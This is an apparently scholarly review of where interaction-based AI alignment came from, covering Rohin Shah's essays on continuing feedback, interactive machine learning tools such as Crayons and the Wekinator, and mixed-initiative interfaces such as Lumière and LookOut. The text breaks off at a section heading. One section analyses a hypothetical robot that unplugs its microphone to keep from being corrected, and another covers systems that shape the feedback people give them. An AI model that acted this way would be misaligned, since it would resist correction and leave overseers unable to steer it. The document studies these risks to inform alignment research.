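# Where Interaction-Based AI Alignment Came From: Interactive Machine Learning, Mixed-Initiative Interfaces and Approval-Directed Agents

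## The proposal of 2018–19: continuing feedback in place of a full statement of values

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. One approach is to write down human values, or learn them from data, and then give them to a machine to carry out. In interaction-based alignment, people instead keep supplying information for as long as the system runs, correcting it when it goes wrong and telling it when they change their minds, and nobody has to finish a statement of human values first.

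Between late 2018 and February 2019, Rohin Shah argued for continuing feedback in place of a full statement of values in *Value Learning*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Perry introduced him in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* as a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Much of what the proposal needs already existed. Researchers on user interfaces and machine learning had built systems that people correct as they go, and in December 2014 Paul Christiano had described an "approval-directed agent", which takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest.

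### Rewards, and two ways of learning what people want

A reward function is a rule that scores what happens. For a dishwashing robot, it might give ten points for every plate washed and subtract fifty for every plate broken. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The scoring in this example is flawed because the robot can earn more points by dirtying clean plates and washing them again. In the lecture slides *The Problem of AI Alignment*, Shah observes that, in general, the right specification gets much harder to provide as tasks get more complex.

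In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person, say while she washes dishes, and works out which reward function would explain what she does. She does not have to write the reward function herself, but people are bad at getting what they want. If she leaves a pan to soak and forgets it for a week, the program should not conclude that she likes dirty pans. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah, observed that one could in principle build in exactly how people fall short of their goals, but that nobody knows this either. Shah had worked on a method that tries to learn a person's errors and goals at the same time.

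Christiano's 2015 essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two meanings of "learning what people want". Ambitious value learning aims at a utility function (a rule for scoring whole courses of events) that is good enough for a machine to maximize in every future situation without asking anyone again. The kitchen robot would need to know what the household ultimately cares about, well enough to run the home even if the family's circumstances changed completely. Narrow value learning aims at what a person wants in a limited domain, including her subgoals and her instrumental preferences (the things she wants for the sake of something else). The robot would learn that she wants the table clear by seven and the good knives kept out of the dishwasher, preferences that may no longer hold next month.

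*Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), the announcement of a Cambridge reading group on Shah's essays, called the ambitious version the "traditional" agenda in AI safety, and almost the only option for someone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah treated it as an answer to the problem of defining good behavior, which is a smaller problem than producing it. He let the definition assume unrealistic resources, namely unlimited computing power and data from people placed in arbitrary simulated worlds with false memories of their lives. These assumptions set aside practical problems, such as a machine acting on its utility function before it has finished learning it, or a function that stops being valid once circumstances change. In the discussion below the essay, Shah said he meant to argue that ambitious value learning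 was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

Shah used "narrow" a little differently from Christiano, who meant a system that learns a person's subgoals. Shah meant any method that produces the behavior people want over some range of situations, even if it doesn't represent their preferences, so imitation counts. He ranked these methods by how wide the range is, from a program that works out which food someone likes to one that works out her life goals and helps her reach them. When a reader noticed the difference, Shah replied that he thought both definitions pointed at the same thing. He also agreed that his definition covers approval-directed agents, which puts Christiano's 2014 agent among the tools Shah was recommending.

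### The car without sensors

Shah published *Human-AI Interaction* on 15 January 2019. A few weeks earlier, *Alignment Newsletter 38*, an issue of his weekly digest, had already mentioned viewing alignment as a human-AI interaction problem, with an AI that evolves along with people. The January essay adds an argument from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system using measurements.

The proposal begins with a self-driving car that must get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. This would be possible in principle if someone could predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, then compute all the steering and braking before the car set off. But the predictions will be slightly wrong, and the errors will compound. Engineers therefore give the car sensors so that it can notice and correct deviations while they are still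 small. Keeping a car pointed in roughly the right direction is much easier than computing a perfect trip.

Shah adds that control theorists can prove guarantees of this kind, particularly for tasks of motion, even against an adversary who pushes the system about, provided that there is a limit to how hard the adversary can push. A simplified model, which is not in his essay, shows where the guarantee comes from. Let *d* be the car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, starting at zero, and let each mile change it as follows:

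*d*(next mile) = *d*(this mile) + steering + push

The push is whatever nobody could foresee, and it moves the car at most 10 centimeters a mile in either direction. The trip is about 380 miles. If all the steering is fixed before departure, an adversary can add it up and push every time in the direction of the total. The car then ends at least 38 meters off course, whatever the plan. If the car instead measures its displacement *d* each mile and steers by exactly −*d*, it cancels all its past error and leaves only the latest push. It is then never more than 10 centimeters off course, however long the trip is. If the sensor misreads by up to 5 centimeters, the car stays within 15.

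*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay on keeping AI systems aligned while they improve themselves, makes a similar point with the example of a rocket bound for Mars. Turbulence and small fluctuations in thrust shift the rocket's angle as it leaves the atmosphere, which makes it miss Mars by millions of kilometers. Physicists who considered only the launch angle might well conclude that the problem can't be solved.

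In the comparison with alignment, ambitious value learning corresponds to computing the trip in advance, because the utility function has to specify how to behave in all possible environments, including ones no person has thought of. The pushes correspond to changes in what people want as they meet new technologies and surroundings, and the sensor readings correspond to fresh data from people about what they want now. A household that bought a robot to wash plates may later have a baby, start to dislike noise after eight in the evening, and eventually get a device that makes plates obsolete. If the robot still works from the family's preferences on its first day, its behavior matches what they want less closely with each change.

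The conclusion applies only to a system that acts autonomously over a long period and does only narrow value learning. Such a system needs a feedback mechanism to keep it on track, because the person's instrumental values will change over that period. Shah told a reader that by a long period he meant something like centuries. The conclusion does not cover a robot that clears one table and switches itself off. The argument also does not show that ambitious value learning is impossible, only that without it something else has to supply the missing information. The claim is close to true by definition, because a system that has learned today's wishes and cannot predict tomorrow's needs some other way to learn them.

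The mechanism also does not have to be explicit. Shah allowed that an AI might keep gathering information about what people want simply because that is an effective way to help them, without designers making it consult a human every few steps. He required every alignment proposal to have some way of taking in what humans want in radically different circumstances. He applied this even to indirect normativity, in which the AI does whatever idealized or simulated people would decide on after long reflection. Those people, he wrote, should have experiences similar to those of real people, since otherwise their feedback will be poor. An explicit mechanism is still a good way to make sure that there is one, and the essay goes on to consider a system that deliberately collects fresh data and constantly applies narrow value learning to it.

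### A learner worth disabling

The simplest system of this sort keeps a running estimate of the reward function, updates it whenever people give it new information, and uses the latest estimate to choose every action. Shah saw that such a system has an incentive to disable its own learning.

Suppose the kitchen robot's current estimate counts only washed plates. The robot predicts that the family will soon complain about the noise, and that the complaint will change the estimate so that it stops washing at night. Under its current estimate, leaving those plates unwashed is a loss, which the robot can prevent without lowering its score by unplugging its microphone. The plan that includes unplugging the microphone therefore scores higher, even though the complaint is the information the designers wanted the robot to have. Shah remarked that such a system has inconsistent preferences over time,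 since at each moment it treats the expected change in its own reward as something to prevent.

This is a convergent instrumental subgoal, an intermediate aim that serves nearly any final goal. Other examples are staying switched on and acquiring resources. The worry applies to goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected contribution to an outcome they pursue. The car's controller is not such an agent. It steers by the sensor and has no plan that would go better with the sensor unplugged, so in this respect the analogy makes the AI look safer than it is.

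A reader proposed several repairs. The designers could penalize tampering with the learner by more than the system could gain from it, or they could make rewards count for more as the system becomes more certain of them, so that continued learning pays off. Shah found the penalty promising and said he had not thought of it. He agreed that uncertainty could help, and took it up in his next essay. Both repairs depend on the learner, however. For example, a penalty for tampering protects the system only if the system correctly understands what tampering is.

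A more fundamental fix would be to build a system that is not goal-directed. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah argued that no theorem rules this out. Coherence arguments imply that an agent with preferences should act as if maximizing expected utility, or else others can exploit it, but they do not imply that an intelligent system must have preferences about the world. Shah's alternatives included a system that follows instructions with common sense, a collection of AI services that each work on a short, bounded task, and a corrigible AI, which is disposed to help rather than hinder people who want to correct it or shut it down. He referred readers to Christiano for the details of corrigibility, and did not claim to know how to build any of these systems.

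*Human-AI Interaction* connects this to feedback. If the goals come from a human, the human and machine together may pursue them efficiently while the machine alone pursues nothing, and this arrangement requires interaction. The idea is attractive but faces real objections. Shah expected economic pressure to favor goal-directed systems by default. A commenter on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* added that goal-directed agents have a developed theory, while a theory of corrigibility might not exist even in principle. The commenter also argued that every scheme with a human in the loop inherits the human's faults, including openness to manipulation. Shah strongly agreed about the missing theory and called it the biggest downside of the approach, but he was more optimistic than the commenter because he thought an adequate solution did not have to be formal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence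 arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, later disputed the argument about coherence. Her title implies that coherence pushes an AI toward goal-directed behavior even if it may not compel it. If she is right, builders would have to work against that pressure to keep a system from having goals of its own.

### People as sensors

The other two difficulties concern the people who supply the feedback. As AI systems become more powerful, they may need answers about situations that are too hard for anyone to comprehend. Shah was fairly relaxed about this. If only very difficult questions remain, people have probably already answered the simple ones, and those are probably enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. AI can also help people understand what they are judging. He mentioned recursive reward modeling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger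 and colleagues, 2018) had proposed two months before. The basic scheme learns a reward function from interaction with the user and then trains an agent on it by reinforcement learning. In the recursive form, agents trained this way on easier tasks help the user evaluate harder ones.

The reply about simple questions seems hasty because it treats subtle values as the reason a question is hard to answer. Often the facts are hard to establish even though the value judgment is trivial. Everyone agrees that a chemical plant shouldn't leak poison, but very few people could tell from ten thousand pages of machine-written drawings whether a particular plant will. An overseer can face that sort of question on the first day, before anyone has dealt with the simple parts. The reply about AI assistance does address such cases, and the defense of the proposal depends mostly on it.

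People, unlike a driver going to Los Angeles, do not know their own goal, which Shah called an important disanalogy. In the model above, a sensor error of 5 centimeters did little harm because the car's position could be measured against a lane, but that measurement is useless if nobody knows where the lane runs. People are still finding out what they want, and the order in which they hear arguments may affect the result. The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* considered this case, noting that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but never hears B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears only B. A system that talks to people all day will have some influence over which argument they hear. Shah concluded that people cannot always be relied on for adequate feedback, and that someone must also manage the process by which they learn what they want.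 He treated manipulation as part of this problem. The essay leaves open how to manage that process, and more frequent feedback will not help if the system has shaped the feedback.

### Four working parts, and the test for influence

An explicit mechanism of the kind Shah described needs at least four parts, though he did not list them in this way:

- A correction loop, by which people see what the system has learned or done, change it, and see the effect of the change.
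- A rule for when to ask. A robot told to fetch an apple might check whether the person means the fruit or the computer, or might report that the shop is an hour away. A reader offered examples like these under the essay, and Shah replied that for a superhuman system it was an open question how much the AI should infer for itself and how much it should ask.
- An interpretation of feedback. When the person says "no", she may mean that the last action was bad, that the whole plan is bad, or that the robot should do something else next.
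- An object of judgment. People can rate an action as the system proposes it, or they can rate the outcome once it has come about, and a system trained on ratings of outcomes has more reason to plan far ahead.

The following sections trace these parts through earlier work on interactive machine learning, mixed-initiative interfaces, agents taught by human reward, and Christiano's approval-directed agent. Finding a part in earlier work does not show that Shah took it from there. Documenting influence requires a trace, such as a citation, a link or an acknowledgment by the author. Corrigibility is an easy case because Shah refers his readers to Christiano by name. Two pieces of work resemble each other if they share a mechanism, whether or not one influenced the other. The Mars rocket of 2025 closely resembles Shah's car, for example, but navigators have corrected their courses for centuries,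 and two writers could easily have made the comparison independently. Even a citation does not prove influence, since an author may have read the cited work after having the idea. If there is no citation, the author may still have known the work, but resemblance is the most that anyone can claim.

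## Interactive machine learning: models built by training, inspecting and correcting

Correction loops were already in use in 2003. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, wanted interface designers to be able to use a camera as an input device, so that a program could follow someone's hand or the red dot of a laser pointer. Such a program needs a classifier, a rule that sorts things into classes, to label each pixel of an image as, for example, skin or background. Anyone can point to the hand in a photograph, but writing a rule that finds it takes knowledge of image processing, and in their experience adjusting such a rule manually could take weeks or months.

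Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed that users repeatedly train a classifier, view its output and correct it, using a tool named Crayons. Their companion paper of the same year, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, explains how the cycle works. The designer loads some photographs and creates a "crayon" for each class. She paints a few strokes on the hand with the skin crayon and a few on the table with the background crayon, leaving most of the picture unpainted. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels, applies it to every pixel, and lays the result over the photograph as a semi-transparent layer, so the designer can see the photograph, her own paint and the classifier's predictions together.

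In their example, the first classifier mistook much of the hand for background, so the designer painted the missed parts as skin. The next classifier found most of the hand but also mistook some of the background for skin, so she painted those areas as background and trained again. Once one image looks right, the designer moves to the next and corrects that.

To test the tool, Fails and Olsen took four problems they had previously solved by ordinary programming and labeled every pixel of the training images by hand. Five briefly trained users then worked on each problem until their classifier matched these labels on 98% of pixels, which never took longer than seven minutes. On average they needed 39 seconds for a laser spot, about a minute for a robot car on a carpet, two and a half minutes for paper cards on a table, and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin.

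These times are impressive, but the test was lenient. Fails and Olsen acknowledged that five users were too few for statistical significance, and they did not time anyone programming the same classifiers by hand. The 98% target applied to the images users were painting on, so the test does not show how well the classifiers would work on new ones. The target is also a poor measure for small objects. A laser dot probably covers far less than 2% of an image, in which case a classifier that labeled everything as background would have passed.

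### Why speed came before accuracy

Fails and Olsen chose their algorithm based on what the user needed. Classical machine learning, they wrote, assumes a few carefully chosen features (the measurements a classifier uses) and limited training data. The classifier must perform excellently on new cases, and training can take days. These assumptions did not hold for Crayons. The designer did not know which features mattered, so Crayons computed about 175 for each pixel from its color and the colors of the regions around it. Examples were plentiful, typically around 100,000, because one brush stroke labels many pixels. The designer could also correct the classifier if it went wrong on a new picture.

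Training therefore had to finish within one to three seconds. A quick, mediocre learner can beat a slow, good one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20% of the pixels start out wrong, and that each round of painting and training with the quick learner takes ten seconds and halves the errors. After five rounds, or less than a minute, 0.6% of the pixels are wrong. A better learner that removes 90% of the errors per round but takes ten minutes leaves 2% wrong after the first round. The quick learner's advantage lasts only while corrections keep helping, and Fails and Olsen noted that the classifier converges only if the features contain enough information to separate the classes.

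Neural networks and boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, took too long to train within the time limit. The nearest-neighbor method labels a new pixel by finding the most similar training example. It needs little training but does poorly with so many features, and searching the examples would make the finished classifier too slow to track a moving hand. Fails and Olsen chose decision trees, which sort each pixel by a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the redness above 140?"

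The algorithm builds a tree by looking for the test that best separates the classes. It measures how mixed a group is by its impurity, for which one common formula is

impurity = 1 − (share of skin)² − (share of background)²

A set of 100 painted pixels, half skin and half background, has an impurity of 0.5. If a test on redness splits them into one group of 45 skin and 5 background pixels and another of 5 skin and 45 background, the impurity of each group falls to 0.18. A test that leaves both groups evenly mixed keeps the impurity at 0.5, so the algorithm picks redness and then repeats the search within each group. It leaves out useless features without involving the designer.

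Even this was too slow, because each feature offers many possible thresholds. Fails and Olsen therefore had the algorithm consider only thresholds in the middle fifth of a feature's values, which split the examples into two groups of roughly equal size. The resulting trees are shallow, since about 17 halvings can separate 100,000 examples. The shortcut can miss the best test, and Fails and Olsen accepted that the classifier learned less well. Designers made up for it by correcting more often. If a better classifier was needed, a slower algorithm could train one on the painted examples after the session.

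The users' behavior supports the choice. Those who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who laboriously added many pixels before each round. Four of the five users said they had concentrated on which pixels the classifier was getting right and wrong.

This resembles how Shah's car uses its sensors, since both rely on frequent correction instead of foresight. But in Crayons the feedback mostly happens while the designer is building the classifier, whereas in Shah's proposal it continues for as long as the system acts. The designer's corrections end when she exports the finished classifier to another program. If it fails there, someone has to notice, return to Crayons and paint on new images.

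### The user's place in ordinary training

People who know what a model is for usually have to work through specialists to build and correct it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on the users of interactive learning systems, describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners helped biochemists group proteins by structure. The practitioners would produce a grouping and meet with the biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted their settings, recomputed everything and called another meeting. Frustrated by the delays, the practitioners eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

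Machine learning is interactive because of how the model is updated, not merely because a human gives feedback, which the project had from the start. The review names three properties of these updates: they are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (each change is small). This lets a user see how her input affected the model. If the model changes in twenty ways after a month, she can't tell which of her comments was responsible.

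In *Interactive Machine Learning*, the slides for a course he taught at MIT in 2013, Knox added the condition that the person must intend her input to teach. She must also be in a tight loop with the learner. A system that detects credit card fraud does not qualify, even if staff teach it, because there is no tight loop. Neither does a game that collects labels from players before any learning starts. Knox gave spam filters with a button for marking messages as a borderline case.

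*Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000) tested the opposite extreme from the protein project, with users building whole decision trees themselves. The paper came out three years before Crayons. The review credits Fails and Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to research on human-computer interaction, but Ware and colleagues had already used it in their title. Their software, *userClassifier*, shows the data as a scatter plot of two attributes chosen by the user. She draws a polygon around a cluster of points to separate them from the rest, and repeats this with new plots until she has a tree. At any branch, she can hand the rest of the work to an algorithm.

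Users who were not experts in the subject often built good classifiers this way. The journal version, *Interactive machine learning* (2001), also reported that users could build models that competed with those of state-of-the-art algorithms. Users did well when a few attributes were enough for good predictions, but algorithms did better when many attributes interacted.

A plot of two attributes can hide a pattern that depends on three. Suppose mushrooms may or may not have white gills, a ring and a smell, with all eight combinations equally common, and a mushroom is poisonous when it has an odd number of these features. In a plot of any two features, every cluster is half poisonous and half edible, so there is nothing to draw a polygon around. More attributes also mean more plots, and 20 attributes give 190. Crayons avoids the problem by having the designer judge the output, which she can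 see, and leaving the choice among 175 features to the algorithm.

### Letting the learner choose the questions

In Crayons the designer chooses which pixels to paint, while in active learning the program selects the examples for a person to label. A common rule is to select the example whose label the model is least certain of.

A program that chooses which examples a person labels can need far fewer labels. Suppose it must learn the length above which a reader finds a message too long, and has 1,000 messages sorted by length. If she judges the middle message, then the middle of whichever half still contains the boundary, and so on, the program needs at most ten answers. With messages picked at random, it might need hundreds. But if she gives one wrong answer early on, the program discards the half with the true boundary and never returns to it.

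*Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Brigham Young University, pointed out that Crayons did not tell users which pixels to label or when they were done. The thesis compared seven active learning techniques in simulations and with users. Three of them, designed for Crayons, performed about as well as the others with much less computation. It also proposed using an estimate of accuracy to show when the work was complete.

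Research on active learning often calls the person who supplies the labels an "oracle". The word suits paid annotators who answer questions for hours better than it suits someone teaching a robot. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared three ways for a robot to ask questions while a person taught it by example: at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher explicitly invited a question.

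Active learning sped up the robot's progress, but people found the constant questions annoying and the exchange lopsided. The review recounts that their understanding of how the robot learned also got worse. Some participants said they would "turn their brain off", and others lost track of what they were teaching. Guillory and Bilmes, whom the review also cites, reported similar reactions to a system that asked people about movies.

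The number of labels doesn't measure this burden. A robot that needs half as many answers may not save its teacher any effort if each question breaks her train of thought, a problem interface designers had been working on for years. The lesson may also suffer, because a teacher who no longer follows what the robot knows can still answer each question correctly but is less likely to notice that it has never asked about something important.

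Questions can also inform the teacher. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz gave a robot named Simon gestures to ask about a demonstration. They considered active learning transparent by nature, because a question reveals where the model is uncertain. This is compatible with the finding that people lost track. An occasional question shows the teacher a gap in what the robot has learned, but when the robot asks at every turn, it controls the lesson and she has no time to consider what its questions reveal.

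The kind of question a learner asks also matters. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguished three kinds. A robot learning to pour might ask whether it just poured correctly (a label query), ask to be shown what to do when the cup is in an awkward place (a demonstration query), or ask whether the height of the jug matters (a feature query). The answer to a feature query could settle many cases at once. In a Georgia Tech news release about the work, Cakmak said people are not very good at teaching robots because they don't understand how robots learn.

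### Seeing what the model has learned

A learning system could show people why it made a prediction and let them correct the reason. The review describes a 2007 experiment in which Stumpf and colleagues studied what feedback people would give an email classifier if the interface did not limit them. They showed participants mockups of the classifier's predictions with three types of explanation, and asked them to correct its mistakes in any way they liked. The mockups were on paper so that nobody would mistake the system for a finished product. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback of many kinds, evidently more than they could have expressed through labels alone.

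Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) developed this into a method in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. In explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction to the user, and the user explains any correction to the system. An email program might show that it filed a message under "travel" because it contains the word "flight". If the message is about a flight of stairs at the office, moving it to another folder shows the program only that this message was in the wrong place. Reducing the weight of "flight" corrects the reason for the mistake and affects every later message with that word.

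Kulesza and colleagues compared their prototype with a traditional learning system. Explanatory debugging increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The second figure is an upper limit, so the typical gain may well have been smaller. The method also depends on explanations that match how the model works. If a program displayed plausible reasons that had little to do with its predictions, the user would be correcting those reasons rather than the model.

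Users may also want to tell a system which mistakes matter most. Knox's slides include ManiMatrix, a 2010 tool by Kapoor and colleagues that displays a table of a classifier's errors. In an example about choosing a place for a party, the table shows six cloudy days that the classifier wrongly predicted would be rainy. The user can click an arrow to ask for fewer errors of that kind. ManiMatrix then recomputes the classifier's boundaries, highlights every other number that changed, and indicates when it cannot meet the request. Many people can look at a table and say that one number is too high, but few could specify in advance how bad each possible outcome is, which would take nine numbers for three kinds of weather and a hundred for ten categories.

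Comparing models also helps when a user wants to take back something she taught. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010), in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, questioned the assumption that the interaction should be about which class an object belongs to. People who could examine several possible models during training naturally began to revise their work. A user who sees only the latest model cannot easily tell whether her last few examples improved it or made it worse.

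### Goals that form during the work

The users described so far knew what they wanted but had trouble communicating it. Musicians who trained their own instruments with the Wekinator, a program that learns a connection between gestures and sounds, often began with a less definite goal. A user might hold an arm high in front of a webcam while selecting one sound and hold it low while selecting another. The program then trains a model that produces sounds for the positions in between. She plays the result, listens, and adds or removes examples.

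Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, reported three studies of people using the Wekinator. Seven composers at Princeton met for three hours a week over ten weeks and mostly built new instruments. Twenty-one students, most of whom knew little about machine learning, each built a system that triggered sounds when it recognized certain gestures, and another that they could play continuously. A professional cellist trained classifiers to recognize her bowing from sensors in the bow.

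The users judged their models by more than correctness. Some wanted a complex response, and some valued unexpected results. Fiebrink and colleagues also compared the users' opinions with scores from cross-validation. In this standard test, the program repeatedly sets aside some of the examples, trains on the rest and checks its predictions on those it set aside. Models with higher scores did not necessarily get higher ratings, even from users who cared a great deal about accuracy on new gestures.

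This can happen because cross-validation assumes that future gestures will resemble the recorded ones. If the cellist records only slow, careful strokes, the model can score almost perfectly and then fail in a concert. Adding fast, untidy strokes to the examples may lower the score while making the model more useful to her. She can hear the difference when she plays, but the score depends only on the examples she recorded.

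Users also learned from working with the models. Students learned to recognize noise in their examples and to give clearer ones. The cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Fiebrink and colleagues found that users learned which models were easy or possible to build, and sometimes redefined the problem or changed their plans for the model as a result.

This may be ordinary good sense, since composers have always written for the instruments they have. It could also mean that students settled for less than they wanted because the software made something else easier. The studies don't show which reading is right, because nobody recorded what the students would have wanted from a more capable system. The evidence is also informal in places. The composers were helping to design the program, and the students were using it for a graded assignment.

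Changing one's mind is part of making art, but goals also shift in much duller tasks. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, studied people who sort items into categories to provide training data. They used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of the category as she works. Someone labeling web pages about travel may accept a page about luggage early on, then see fifty shopping pages and decide that luggage doesn't count. Her early labels now contradict her later ones, and a model trained on all of them learns a mixture of two ideas.

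To find out how common this is, the researchers asked nine machine-learning experts to label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. According to the slides of the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, the experts repeated their earlier label 81.7% of the time on average, changing about 37 labels each. For six of the nine, the change was statistically significant on a test of symmetry.

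The choice of test matters because people also make careless mistakes. If an expert is equally careless in both sessions, about as many labels should change from yes to no as from no to yes. If her idea of the category has become stricter, most changes should go from yes to no. With *a* changes in one direction and *b* in the other, the usual test for yes-or-no labels computes

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

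and treats values above about 3.8 as unlikely to be chance. An expert with 20 changes one way and 17 the other would score 0.24, which looks like carelessness. One with 30 and 7 would score 14.3. The result for six of the experts therefore suggests that their standards had moved, although nine people is a small group and the test can't show why they moved.

The proposed remedy, structured labeling, lets people sort items into groups within each category and tag the groups. The person labeling travel pages can put luggage shops together, and if she later decides that they don't belong, she can move them all at once. In the experiments, people labeled more consistently with this tool than with ordinary labels. A person can apply a poor definition consistently, but the groups at least let her see her definition while she is still working it out.

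This gives some support to Shah's point that people do not know their own goal, because experts could not keep to one definition for a month even in a task as simple as sorting pages. Structured labeling helps the person notice that the definition has changed and decide which labels should stand, whereas a program that simply asked for another thousand labels would collect them under a changing definition.

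### Where the comparison with alignment stops

In almost all these tasks, the user can recognize a good result when she sees or hears it. The Crayons designer cannot write a rule for skin, but she can tell immediately that the classifier has missed a thumb. This ability makes rapid correction so useful. It is missing in cases like the chemical plant, where revised drawings every three seconds would not help the overseer judge the design. The hand-built decision trees show a mild form of this problem, since people did worse than algorithms once the pattern involved more attributes than they could take in.

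Explanations and well-chosen questions might help people judge a wider range of results, but none of these studies tested this on results that users could not assess at all. An explanation of such a result would also need checking.

These models also have no reason to prefer one answer from the user over another. A decision tree in Crayons sorts pixels. It does not plan or pursue any outcome that the designer could hinder by painting over its mistakes. A robot with active learning does choose what to ask, but in these methods it chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty, and either answer does that. Research on tools like Crayons could not have uncovered the kitchen robot's incentive to unplug its microphone, because those tools had no such incentive.

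Recommender systems, which the review calls perhaps the most familiar examples of interactive machine learning, come closer to the boundary. A system trained only to predict how a viewer will rate a film is not rewarded for changing her taste. If its builders instead trained it to maximize her viewing over the next year, it could raise its score by steering her toward tastes that are easier to satisfy.

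But a model can influence its user without any such incentive. The Wekinator's models had none, yet some students changed what they were trying to make after hearing what the models could do.

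## Mixed-initiative interfaces: deciding when to act, ask or wait

The Wekinator learns only when its user records examples and trains it. Software that also acts without being asked needs a rule for when to do so. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software may take the next step, and the software decides whether to act, ask or wait.

The idea that people and computers could share the initiative is older than the personal computer. Licklider (1960) wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that in earlier man-machine systems, the human operator supplied the initiative and the machine merely extended his arm or eye. Licklider, a psychologist, had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over this routine work and even suggest courses of action,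 while people set the goals and judged the results. In 1970, Jaime Carbonell's tutoring program SCHOLAR let either side lead a conversation, so both the student and the program could ask questions about the geography of South America.

By the 1990s researchers disagreed about how much initiative software should have. Ben Shneiderman favored direct manipulation, in which the user handles visible objects herself, such as by dragging a file into a folder. Pattie Maes favored agents that watch the user and do some of her work for her. The two published a debate in 1997. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the approaches. He thought that the agents of the time guessed badly at people's goals, gave too little weight to the downsides of acting, acted at bad times, and left users few ways to guide them or repair the results.

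### Guessing what a spreadsheet user needs

Horvitz knew these problems from Lumière, a Microsoft project begun in 1993 to infer Excel users' needs from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, describes how, before automating these inferences, the team tested whether human experts could make them. The team gave volunteers spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see a volunteer's screen but did not know her task.

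The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and their bad advice caused problems for users. Suppose a user wants to add up a column, but an expert thinks she wants a chart and types a tip about charts. She opens the chart menu to see whether it helps, and the expert takes this as confirmation and sends another tip. Horvitz and colleagues observed this sort of spiral even though the volunteers knew the system was experimental. The spiral is a small precedent for Shah's worry about feedback that a system has itself shaped, though the experts were only trying to help. With practice, they became more cautious, offering advice in small steps and beginning it with "if you are trying to do x".

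Lumière replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a model that links causes to the evidence they tend to produce. To use invented numbers, suppose a user needs help 10% of the time, and pauses in 60% of the moments when she needs help and 15% of the others. A pause then raises the probability that she needs help from 10% to 31%. If she has also been searching through several menus, which is five times as likely when she needs help as when she doesn't, the probability rises to 69%. This second step assumes that pausing and searching are independent once we know whether she needs help. Lumière also gave older evidence less weight, and the experts set how many further actions it took for an observation to lose half its weight.

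The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, it opened a small window of advice, which included a "volume control" for adjusting the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed.

In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, the animated character best known as a paperclip. It kept the Bayesian inference and extended it to thousands of possible goals in each Office program. But it had no lasting profile of the user and did not take her competence into account. It used only her most recent actions, and ignored even those when she typed a question. It also omitted the calculation of whether she would welcome help at that moment, so it showed the results of its inference only when she asked for them.

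Many people nevertheless remember the Assistant for interrupting them. Lumière's estimate of whether help was welcome could not have caused those interruptions, because the product did not use it. The Assistant's bad reputation is therefore weak evidence against software that estimates whether an interruption is worthwhile before making it.

### LookOut

Horvitz's 1999 paper focuses on the decision that the Office Assistant left out. His main example is LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook's mail and calendar.

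When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that she will want to see her calendar or make an appointment. The estimate comes from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability is high enough, LookOut searches the text for a date and time. For example, it works out that "tomorrow" in yesterday's message means today. It then fills in an appointment, which the user can edit before saving. If it can't identify a particular day, it shows her calendar for the most likely week instead.

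LookOut uses a separate model to decide when to offer help with scheduling. Users spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut delays its offer according to the length of the message. It can also learn an individual user's timing by watching her. If she doesn't answer a question, it withdraws after a while, but it waits longer if it calculates that she probably wants the service.

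Horvitz set out twelve principles, most of which LookOut illustrates. Automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand. The software should consider how unsure it is of the user's goal, what the user is attending to, and the benefits and drawbacks of acting. It should ask when the answer would settle an important doubt. The user should be able to start it, stop it and refine its results easily. Bad guesses should cause little trouble, and the software should offer a less precise service when it might get a more precise one wrong. The other principles are that it should be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

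### The threshold for acting

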